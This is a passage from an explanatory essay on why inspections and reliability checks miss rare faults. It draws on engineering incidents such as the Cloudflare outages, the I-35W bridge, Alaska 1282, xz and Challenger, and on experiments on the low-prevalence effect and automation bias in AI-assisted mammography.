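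Staff turned off the testing tool with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a firewall rule that misbehaves. Most rules do something simple to a request, such as blocking or logging it, but the tool relied on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. Staff followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, though never on an execute rule. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule. Other code then tried to read the results that an execute rule normally produces, and raised an error because there were none. The mistake in that code had gone unnoticed for many years.

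Cloudflare's engineers could have listed the few actions a rule can take and marked which ones the killswitch had ever disabled. But someone would first have had to think of checking rule actions against the killswitch, and a large system has many such pairs. If it has 50 controls and 40 kinds of object they might apply to, there are 2,000 pairs, and testing each for an hour would take one engineer about a year.

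Cloudflare already knew about another weakness that made the outage worse. It sent the killswitch command through a system that delivers changes to every server within seconds, without trying them on a few servers first. The company had been reviewing this system since an outage on 18 November but had not finished improving it. As a result, the apparently trivial change to a testing tool reached the whole network at once, while the firewall change went out gradually.

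### When safety features take part in the failure

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, has conjectured that once a system becomes reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a component meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage involved both. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), he argues that all reliability features add complexity, which can create failures nobody foresaw.

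The November outage also fits his conjecture. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a file listing the traits that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. Programmers had limited the file to 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in use, to prevent the software from using too much memory. A change to database permissions, meant to improve security and reliability, then filled the file with duplicates. When the file exceeded the limit, the software that handled traffic crashed. Prince listed more killswitches among the planned improvements. An existing killswitch helped cause the next outage 17 days later.

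Even if most major incidents involve reliability features, those features may not have become more dangerous. One part's share of failures can rise simply because other failures have become rarer, as in the online shop, where reviewers removed most checkout faults but never looked at the recovery routine.

Cloudflare had also used its killswitch to limit several earlier incidents. To decide whether the switch was worth having, its engineers would need to compare the downtime those uses had prevented with the 25 minutes of downtime in December.

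### A part left out of the calculation

On 1 August 2007, the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed into the Mississippi River, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Steel trusses supported its main span, and flat pieces of steel called gusset plates joined the beams of each truss. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the plates at several joints, including those where the collapse began, were half an inch thick when they should have been about an inch. The NTSB concluded in *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) that the designers had known how to calculate the stress in such plates but had not done all the necessary calculations.

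State engineers could later have found the error in 1979 and again in the 1990s, when they calculated the bridge's load rating, the weight of traffic it can safely carry. But the national guidance on load ratings did not cover gusset plates, and neither did the computer programs that states commonly used. Engineers assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined, and apparently no earlier collapse had given them reason to doubt this. The state therefore believed the bridge's weakest point was in a different section.

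Meanwhile, the bridge became heavier. A thicker road surface added in 1977 contributed 13% of the final load on the beam where the collapse started, and new barriers added in 1998 contributed 5%. On the afternoon of the collapse, a construction crew placed sand, gravel and equipment above the weak joints. Together they weighed about 3% as much as the bridge but contributed about 11% of the load on that beam.

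The gusset plates were in plain view, and inspectors examined the bridge every year, twice as often as federal rules required. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that plates at the joints that later failed had bowed by roughly half an inch to an inch. One inspection engineer noticed the bowing and discussed it with a colleague, but decided it dated from construction, partly because he had learned as a student that gusset plates are two or three times as strong as they need to be. He didn't record it because the inspections were meant to find deterioration, not design problems. The load ratings and the inspections both depended on the belief that gusset plates are stronger than necessary, so they were not fully independent safeguards.

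An engineer could have listed the parts missing from load ratings by comparing the guidance with the drawings of any truss bridge. A warning also came in 1996, when four gusset plates on a highway bridge in Ohio buckled as a truck drove over it. Engineers mainly blamed corrosion, although an analysis also found that some plates were somewhat underdesigned. The Federal Highway Administration issued no advisory, because inspection standards already covered corrosion.

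The drawings of the I-35W bridge also showed a violation of the design rules, which required engineers to stiffen the edge of a plate if its unsupported length was more than 48 times the plate's thickness. At the joints that failed, the unsupported edge was 30 inches long and the plate half an inch thick, a ratio of 60. A search for violations of this rule would have drawn attention to the plates, although stiffening would not have saved them.

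Such a search would also have raised false alarms. After the collapse, Minnesota examined its other steel truss bridges and closed the DeSoto Bridge in St. Cloud because some of its gusset plates had bent. Those plates also violated the rule about unsupported edges. But consultants concluded that the plates were strong enough and that the bending dated from construction. The inspector in Minneapolis had also attributed the bending he saw to construction.

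Calculating the strength of the plates was a more reliable check. It showed that 16 plates on the Blatnik Bridge in Duluth had too small a safety margin, because workers had added two inches of concrete to the road in the early 1990s. The state closed two of the bridge's four lanes until workers could strengthen the plates.

### Work that left no record

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills a fuselage opening that could otherwise hold an exit door. Four bolts should have kept it from sliding upward out of its fittings. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

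The previous September, someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that other workers could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug during an evening shift when nobody authorised to do so was on duty. The next day, when interior panels already covered the plug, an inspector approved the rivet work by checking the paperwork without looking at the aircraft.

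The removal record would have documented the work and triggered the inspection, so without it neither happened. The omission also hid the problem from anyone who relied on those records. In January 2024, a search of Boeing's records found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a door plug, and all 62 had the required paperwork. But the search could only find documented openings. If an auditor had calculated the percentage of recorded removals that led to an inspection, the calculation would have left out this aircraft entirely.

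The opening did appear in other records. Staff used a log to coordinate the work. On 17 September, someone wrote in it that any removal would first need a removal record, and the next morning someone wrote that a mechanic was opening the door. Anyone who compared this log with the removal records could have found the discrepancy before the aircraft left the factory.

Boeing also knew that workers sometimes failed to create these records. It had substantially revised the procedure 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and 16 regulatory compliance issues had involved the procedure since 2018. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and gave more reasons not to create a record than to create one. Although this history was available, the FAA had not concentrated its audits on the procedure, and none of the 68 alleged violations that its inspectors documented at Renton in the year to September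 2023 referred to it.

Lack of practice may also have contributed, as it may in accidents during plant start-up. According to the records, workers at Renton opened door plugs on only six aircraft from 2022 until this one was in production, although the factory was building at least 30 a month. The only member of the door team with experience of the task was on leave when someone opened this plug. Better training might have prevented the accident even without another inspection.

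### Code hidden from reviewers

In the next case, an attacker exploited a gap in what reviewers read. Many versions of Linux include xz, a free program for compressing files. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful changes to xz and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, this person hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. Some of the instructions for unpacking the code were in the packages that Linux distributors download, but not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look. On some systems, the code would have let the attacker take control of a computer through its remote login service.

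Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. He was not reviewing the code for security. By then, the malicious versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

A program could have listed every difference between the published packages and the public repository. But many projects' packages legitimately contain generated files that the repository lacks, so reviewers would have had to search through many harmless differences. Reviewers could also have listed the test files that a person cannot read, but compression software needs such files for testing, including damaged ones to check how it handles errors.

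Even a complete review of both lists might only have changed the attacker's plan. A badly designed gusset plate stays where it is when inspectors start looking for it, but an attacker who learns that reviewers now examine test files can hide the code somewhere else. Reviewers can make an attack harder by checking more places, but they cannot infer from past attacks where the next one will be.

### A hazard that engineers knew about

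The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap between two segments. The morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a gap.

Engineers examined the shuttle's booster O-rings after flights and had found damage as early as 1981, so this part was not neglected. In 1982, NASA classified the joint that the O-rings sealed as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

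The hazard was already on a list, but listing it did not prevent the accident. More inspections of the joint would probably have produced more evidence of a problem that managers knew about and had come to accept. The engineers instead needed the authority to stop the launch.

### Selection and hindsight

Perrow pointed out that nobody examines the systems that had the same conditions but no accident, and this applies to all of these cases. Many fields in computer programs have never held an unusual value, and most of them probably work. Even after CrowdStrike checked its other templates for the same mismatch, it was unclear how many other untested features the software had, or how many of those were faulty.

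Looking only at cases in which something went wrong can be misleading. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found no clear connection between temperature and O-ring damage when it considered only the earlier shuttle flights with damage, because some of them had launched in warm weather. The connection became obvious when the commission included the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

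Like the runway overrun at Bangkok, each case can also count for or against the claim, depending on who classifies it:

| Case | Reason to call it rarely checked | Reason to call it checked |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | No test had read the 21st value | The template passed several rounds of tests |
| Cloudflare, December | Nobody had used the killswitch on an execute rule | Staff had used it on other rules and followed the procedure |
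| I-35W bridge | Load ratings omitted gusset plates | Inspectors examined the bridge every year |
| Alaska Airlines 1282 | Nobody inspected the closed plug | An inspector approved the rivet work beside it |
| xz | Reviewers seldom read test files | The test files were public |
| Challenger | The shuttle had never launched in such cold weather | Engineers examined the O-rings after flights |

To classify such cases consistently, researchers would have to decide what counts as a check, and how specific it must be, before they read the investigations.

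Hindsight makes the problem worse. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an unfamiliar historical conflict and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, a bowed plate looks like an obvious warning to readers of an accident report who know that the bridge collapsed. Hochstein makes a related point about the December outage. Any change to a system carries some risk, engineers can't treat every change as equally dangerous, and Cloudflare's account doesn't show how risky this one seemed in advance.

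People can also mistake a chance cluster of failures for a trend. Surfing Complexity gives the example of 12 plane crashes that occur independently and at random over a year. The chance of exactly one crash in each month is 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 18,600, so some month will almost certainly have more than one, even if flying has not become more dangerous. Two outages in 17 days are therefore weak evidence that Cloudflare had become less reliable. But the outages were not entirely unrelated, since in both cases a faulty update spread rapidly across the whole network.

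Asking whether someone could have listed a gap beforehand doesn't remove hindsight bias either. Once investigators know that the 21st field failed, they can easily think of a list that would have included it, but they are less likely to think of the lists that would have seemed equally sensible and revealed nothing. An organisation could avoid this by writing its lists before anything fails. For example, it could record which features it has never tested and how much each is used, then count the outages that begin in those features over the next year.

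## Experiments on how inspectors miss rare targets

Inspectors saw the bowed plates on the I-35W bridge and did not report them. Psychologists measure how often people overlook visible things by hiding a known number of targets in pictures and asking people to find them. Many of these experiments vary the prevalence, the fraction of inspected items that contain a target. In most of them, people missed a larger fraction of the targets when targets were rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

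### From one item in two to one in a hundred

The best-known experiment is in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Its displays resembled X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. Participants searched each display for a tool, took as long as they liked, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

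The table applies these miss rates to 10,000 items, assuming no false alarms.

| Prevalence | Targets | Miss rate | Targets missed | Items passed as clean that contain a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 0.3% |

At 1% prevalence, inspectors miss 30 of the 100 targets. They would miss only 7 if they searched as well as they do when targets are common. But the total number of missed targets still falls, from 350 when targets are common to 30 at 1% prevalence. A manager who audited a sample of the passed items would therefore find fewer mistakes as targets became rarer, and might conclude that the inspectors were improving.

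Targets are often much rarer than this in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review article, gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of one gun per 116,394 airport screenings.

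### Kinds of target that almost never appear

One kind of target can be rare even if targets in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

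The rare and common targets were different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise, and a player who missed a bomb lost only points. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what causes misses than an experiment that shows the same target at two frequencies, but they cover far rarer targets than a laboratory could easily study.

If professional inspectors behave similarly, a good average detection rate could hide a serious weakness. Suppose 90 of 100 targets are of common kinds, which inspectors find 92% of the time, and ten are of ultra-rare kinds, which they find 27% of the time. They find about 85 targets overall. But they miss about seven of the 90 common targets and seven of the ten ultra-rare ones, so a tenth of the targets account for half the misses. Mitroff and Biggs give the medical example of architectural distortions, a specific sign of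 possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would see at most two or three.

### Stricter judgement or a shorter search

Psychologists have two main explanations for the low-prevalence effect. Inspectors may demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or they may stop searching sooner.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, shows how the stricter standard would work. Suppose a radiologist gives each scan a suspicion score. Healthy scans score 0 on average and scans with cancer score 2, and both groups vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She reports every scan that scores above some threshold, which is called her criterion. Among 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer, her errors would be as follows:

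| Criterion | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

The radiologist's ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue is the same in every row. If half of the scans showed cancer, a criterion of 1 would give the fewest errors. At 1% prevalence, a criterion of about 3.3 gives the fewest errors, even though it misses 90 of the 100 cancers. If she learned from experience to minimize her total errors, she would therefore miss more cancers. If she instead treated a missed cancer as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be 1.

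A shorter search can produce the same miss rate without any change in judgement. Suppose each bag contains 20 objects, and an airport screener recognises every weapon she looks at. If she examines the objects in random order and stops after 14, she misses 30% of the weapons on average because she never looks at them. Nearly all bags are harmless, so stopping early usually saves time without missing anything.

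Wolfe and colleagues favoured this second explanation because their participants seemed to give up in less time than it usually took to find a target. An eye-tracking experiment cited by Becker and colleagues also supports it. At 10% prevalence, participants had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the other 24%, they had looked at it but failed to recognise or report it.

Later work suggests that both explanations are partly right. In Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, participants set a stricter criterion and were quicker to answer that no target was present when targets were rare than when they were common. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both how people judge each object and when they decide to stop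 searching.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, only one of which worked. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had relaxed their criterion for reporting a target. Another attempt forced participants to answer more slowly, and its failure suggests that hurrying is not the only reason people miss rare targets. This evidence is not conclusive, because participants may have waited before starting to search instead of searching for longer.

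Becker and colleagues removed the option of stopping early. One group of participants watched 24 letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target letter. They had no "absent" key to end a search with. Another group searched still displays, which stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever they answered. Both groups missed a larger share of targets at 10% prevalence than at 40%, by about the same amount.

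In a second experiment, each participant looked for two letters at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. Participants missed the rarer letter more often. Giving up early should make people miss both letters more often, so Becker and colleagues argue that it can't be the main cause. Their result is hard to reconcile with the 76% figure, unless the share of misses due to early stopping depends heavily on the task.

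The direction of the criterion shift may also depend on the task. When people sort coloured dots or decide whether faces look threatening, they sometimes become more willing to apply a label as clear examples become rarer. One proposed reason is that participants in those experiments receive no feedback. Cox (2026) addresses the role of feedback in visual search in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. But the low-prevalence effect doesn't require feedback, because Becker and colleagues found it without telling participants how well they had done.

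### Misses that people can correct

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested the idea that people sometimes notice a rare target just after pressing the key for "absent". Twenty young adults looked for a tool among as many as 18 objects, and half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with a correction key |
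|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed nearly as many targets as the first, including 27% of targets at 2% prevalence. They used the correction key almost entirely to fix misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the low-prevalence effect came mostly from hasty key presses and disappears when people can correct themselves.

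The experiment shows that hasty answers caused many of the misses, but it does not rule out other effects of rarity. The miss rate with corrections still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and a group of ten people was too small to show whether that rise was more than chance. In later searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage, people who could correct their answers still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

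Fleck and Mitroff did not expect hasty answers to matter much in radiology. Their participants usually answered in less than three seconds, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on each bag, which is closer to the pace of the experiment.

### Radiologists at work and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested 14 radiologists during their normal work by slipping 100 mammograms with invented names into a hospital's screening workload over nine months. The radiologists did not notice that these cases were planted. Fifty of the scans showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single laboratory session,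 where the prevalence was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic (15 of 50) and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that a colleague had missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

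The 30% doesn't estimate the hospital's normal miss rate, because Evans and colleagues chose the scans to cover a range of difficulty, and some came from women whose cancer an earlier radiologist had overlooked. The 95% confidence interval for the clinic is also wide, roughly 19% to 44%, because there were only 50 cancers.

The larger problem is that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect a patient. They may also have read more carefully because someone was testing them. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should care more about apparently real patients. They could not avoid the difference in setting, because clinicians would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would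 need thousands of healthy scans.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, ran both conditions in a laboratory and again found that people missed more cancers at low prevalence. Because the setting stayed the same, the result helps to rule out a change of setting as the whole explanation, but it does not show how large the effect is among radiologists at work.

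Other laboratory studies of radiologists found that prevalence had little or no effect. In the most cited, a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues, prevalence did not significantly change radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It doesn't depend on where the reader sets the criterion, so in the signal detection example above it is 0.92 in every row of the table, whether the radiologist misses 16 cancers or 90.

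Gur's and Evans's results conflict less than they seem to, because Gur mainly measured whether radiologists could tell diseased scans from healthy ones, while Evans counted the cancers they failed to report. Gur's null result is therefore compatible with a large rise in missed cancers. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which fits a change of criterion.

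That argument doesn't apply to *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, in which radiologists and novices searched medical images for several kinds of lesion, some rarer than others. Neither group showed a prevalence effect. The task may have been too easy, since people who find nearly every target have little room to get worse. If so, the effect would matter most for faint or ambiguous signs of disease, but the study can't confirm this.

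### Inspected in vain, or never inspected

An inspector can miss a target because she never looked at it, even when the records show that she inspected the item. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography lay in areas the radiologist never searched. In the remaining cases, the radiologist presumably looked at the right area but either failed to recognise the cancer or decided it was harmless. These proportions are nearly the reverse of those in the eye-tracking experiment, so making people search the whole image might help less in a hospital than in a laboratory.

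As with the pump's second yearly test, a second inspection adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. For *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (2024), Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues showed people the same displays twice. Missing a clearly visible target the first time did little to predict missing it again. The cancers that Evans and colleagues hid fit this pattern. If each of the six laboratory readers had an independent 12% chance of missing any cancer, about 46% of the cancers would be found by all six. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, seven (47%) were found by all six, so these cancers don't seem to have been unusually hard to see.

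But two people may not search independently. In one of the seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, two people searched together, and they found no more of the rare targets. Planting extra test targets is another possible remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

In code review, a programmer can approve a change after reading some of its files carefully and others hardly at all. Popular review tools list the files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether a file's position in the list affects how it is reviewed. In 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects, files near the top received more comments than those further down, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of lines added. The later files might still have received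 fewer comments because they had fewer problems, or because the reviewer had already made the same point about an earlier file.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed a code change with two unrelated defects in different files. One group saw one defective file at the top of the list and the other at the bottom, and a second group saw the two swapped. Position made no clear difference to whether reviewers found one of the defects, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would find such a defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when its file came last.

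This experiment varied position, not prevalence, so it doesn't show whether programmers miss more defects when defects are rare. The experiments on rare targets used pictures, most of which people searched for only a few seconds. A code reviewer may read for half an hour and look for many kinds of defect, some common and others extremely rare. The results from Airport Scanner suggest that reviewers would be worst at finding the rarest kinds, but this needs testing with programmers.

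Anyone deciding where to add checks needs to know whether inspectors missed a fault or never received the item that contained it. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes, 100 of which contain a serious defect, and reviewers read a randomly chosen 80% of the changes. If they miss 30% of the defects in what they read, 24 defects get through review and another 20 are in changes that nobody reviewed. Reviewing every change equally well would reduce the total from 44 to 30. Reducing the miss rate to 7% while still reviewing 80% would reduce it to about 26. The company can list the 2,000 unreviewed changes from its records, but those records don't distinguish the 24 defective changes that reviewers approved from the sound ones.

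## Experiments and trials on people who review with AI

An AI system that marks a tumour on a mammogram can keep a radiologist from missing it. But if the system marks nothing, she may take that as a sign that the breast is healthy and search less carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what an automated aid flags or doesn't flag instead of searching for oneself. Much of the evidence about it comes from radiology, where later tests or years of follow-up can establish which scans showed disease.

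### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme to examine the same 60 mammograms twice. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first worked without AI. Six weeks later, they used commercial software that marked any area it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements in both rounds.

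Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software failed to mark it in 14 of them. Readers reported a median of 71% of those 14 cancers (about ten) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it.

The software also wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. Readers raised fewer false alarms on these cases with AI than without it, which suggests they did not simply follow the marks. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

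Wrong AI marks may influence less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that the AI had wrongly marked as "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases.

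In Taib's experiment, readers with AI reported less on both the missed cancers and the wrongly marked healthy scans. But everyone worked without AI first, so the experiment can't fully rule out that readers reported less because they had become stricter between the two rounds for some unrelated reason. Having half of the readers start with AI would have been a better test.

The eye-tracking results suggest that the AI played a part. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On healthy scans it wrongly marked, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that fixations did not change when the AI was correct, though a general change between rounds would probably have affected those scans too. But the differences are tiny. Over a 25-second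 reading, readers would make 11 fixations instead of about 12, which can hardly explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. They probably also judged what they saw differently.

Taib and colleagues deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms and missed 35% of the cancers. The fall of 32 percentage points therefore measures how much harm each AI miss does, not whether readers find more or fewer cancers overall. Hall also notes that the experiment used only one company's software and that the readers had little experience with it. With more experience, they might learn to distrust the software when it flags nothing, or come to rely on it. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance after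 an update.

The researchers advise software companies to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. This is difficult to do by adjusting the marking threshold alone, because lowering it from 10 to 5 would catch some of the missed cancers but also mark more healthy tissue.

Other experiments have found that radiologists often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,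 the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap reflects how much the correct suggestions helped, because the figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones.

### Prompts when cancers are rare

Long before current AI, radiologists used software called computer-aided detection (CAD) to mark suspicious areas on mammograms. It did not live up to expectations. Radiology Today reports a 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women, in which CAD lowered specificity without improving detection.

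Kunar and colleagues tested simulated computer-aided detection on people without medical training, using images of which only 2% contained cancer. A red box marked 60% of the cancers correctly, appeared in the wrong place for 20%, and was absent for the other 20%. Other participants did the same task without any boxes. In two of the experiments, participants looked for a single kind of cancer, and in two others they looked for several kinds of cancerous and benign mass.

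| Condition | Cancers missed, one kind | Cancers missed, several kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Group that never saw boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box in the right place | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Average for the group with boxes | 11.5% | 9.9% |

The averages in the last row weight the three kinds of trial by how often they occurred. With a single kind of cancer, people shown boxes missed two and a half times as many unmarked cancers as the group that never saw boxes. This cancelled the benefit of the correct boxes, so their average miss rate was no better than the unaided group's. With several kinds of cancer, a missing box did no such harm, and the average miss rate was half that of the unaided group.

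Participants who saw boxes also reported a mass on about 36% of the images that contained none, compared with 13% in the group without boxes. They may have missed fewer cancers partly because they had become more willing to report a mass. Both comparisons are also between different groups of 24 people, who may have differed in ability or caution.

One possible remedy is to show prompts only after the reader has searched alone. Later laboratory experiments tested this with similar images, 10% of which contained a cancer. Twenty participants answered first without help, then saw any prompt and answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when prompts appeared immediately, and false alarms did not clearly increase. But the improvement came from cancers where the prompt marked the wrong place. The delay made no clear difference when the AI gave no prompt.

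Some of the improvement may not be real, because participants had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who changed her answer to "present" because of a box around healthy tissue would have received credit for finding a cancer elsewhere in the image. When the prompts were correct, delaying them increased the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%. In a further experiment, participants who could choose whether to see the prompts did so on only 34% of images, and missed more cancers than when the prompts appeared automatically.

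Radiologists who read first can also be misled by bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36% of cases (65 of 180) when they saw it before reading. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression for the AI's wrong one in 34% (61 of 180). Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still advises radiologists to form their own view first. Doing so takes little effort and leaves a record of what the reader thought before the AI could influence her.

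Telling reviewers that the software found no cancer may be worse than showing them no message. In another set of laboratory experiments, 152 participants saw written messages instead of boxes. Some saw a message only when the simulated software flagged a cancer, while others saw one beside every image, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely" when it flagged nothing. Participants who saw a message every time missed more cancers, and the gap between their miss rates for flagged and unflagged cancers was wider.

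### A second reader that objects

Software can also act as a second reader, checking a person's decision and alerting them only if its own result differs. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example* registers an experiment on this arrangement by Jeremy Wolfe, who led the best-known experiment on rare targets. Participants decide whether a display of coloured shapes is "bad" or "not bad" from its main colour. In two earlier experiments in the series, the simulated second reader improved performance when half of the displays were bad. But when only 10% were bad, participants did significantly worse with it than alone.

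The software distinguished bad displays from good ones equally well at both levels of prevalence, but its flags were less likely to be correct when bad displays were rarer. With the settings in the registration, signal detection theory implies that it flags about 73% of bad displays and 5.5% of good ones. If half of the displays are bad, 93% of its flags are correct. If 10% are bad, 60% of its flags are correct, and if only 1% were bad, 12% would be.

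The software's flags are less likely to be correct on displays that a person has already passed, because she has removed most of the bad ones. Suppose that 10% of displays are bad, that she reports 80% of the bad ones and passes 95% of the good ones, and that her errors are independent of the software's. Of every 1,000 displays, she passes 20 bad ones and 855 good ones. The software then flags about 15 of the bad ones and 47 of the good ones. If she ignores these flags, the software can't help her find the bad displays she missed, and if she accepts them, she replaces many correct answers with wrong ones.

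Wolfe planned to follow this up with 12 participants at four levels of prevalence from 10% to 90%. Even 10% is far above the prevalence of cancer in breast screening, and coloured shapes are a poor substitute for mammograms. But the same arithmetic applies to both, so a second reader's objections may be usually right in a test with many cancers and usually wrong in a clinic, where cancer is much rarer.

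### Combining two opinions

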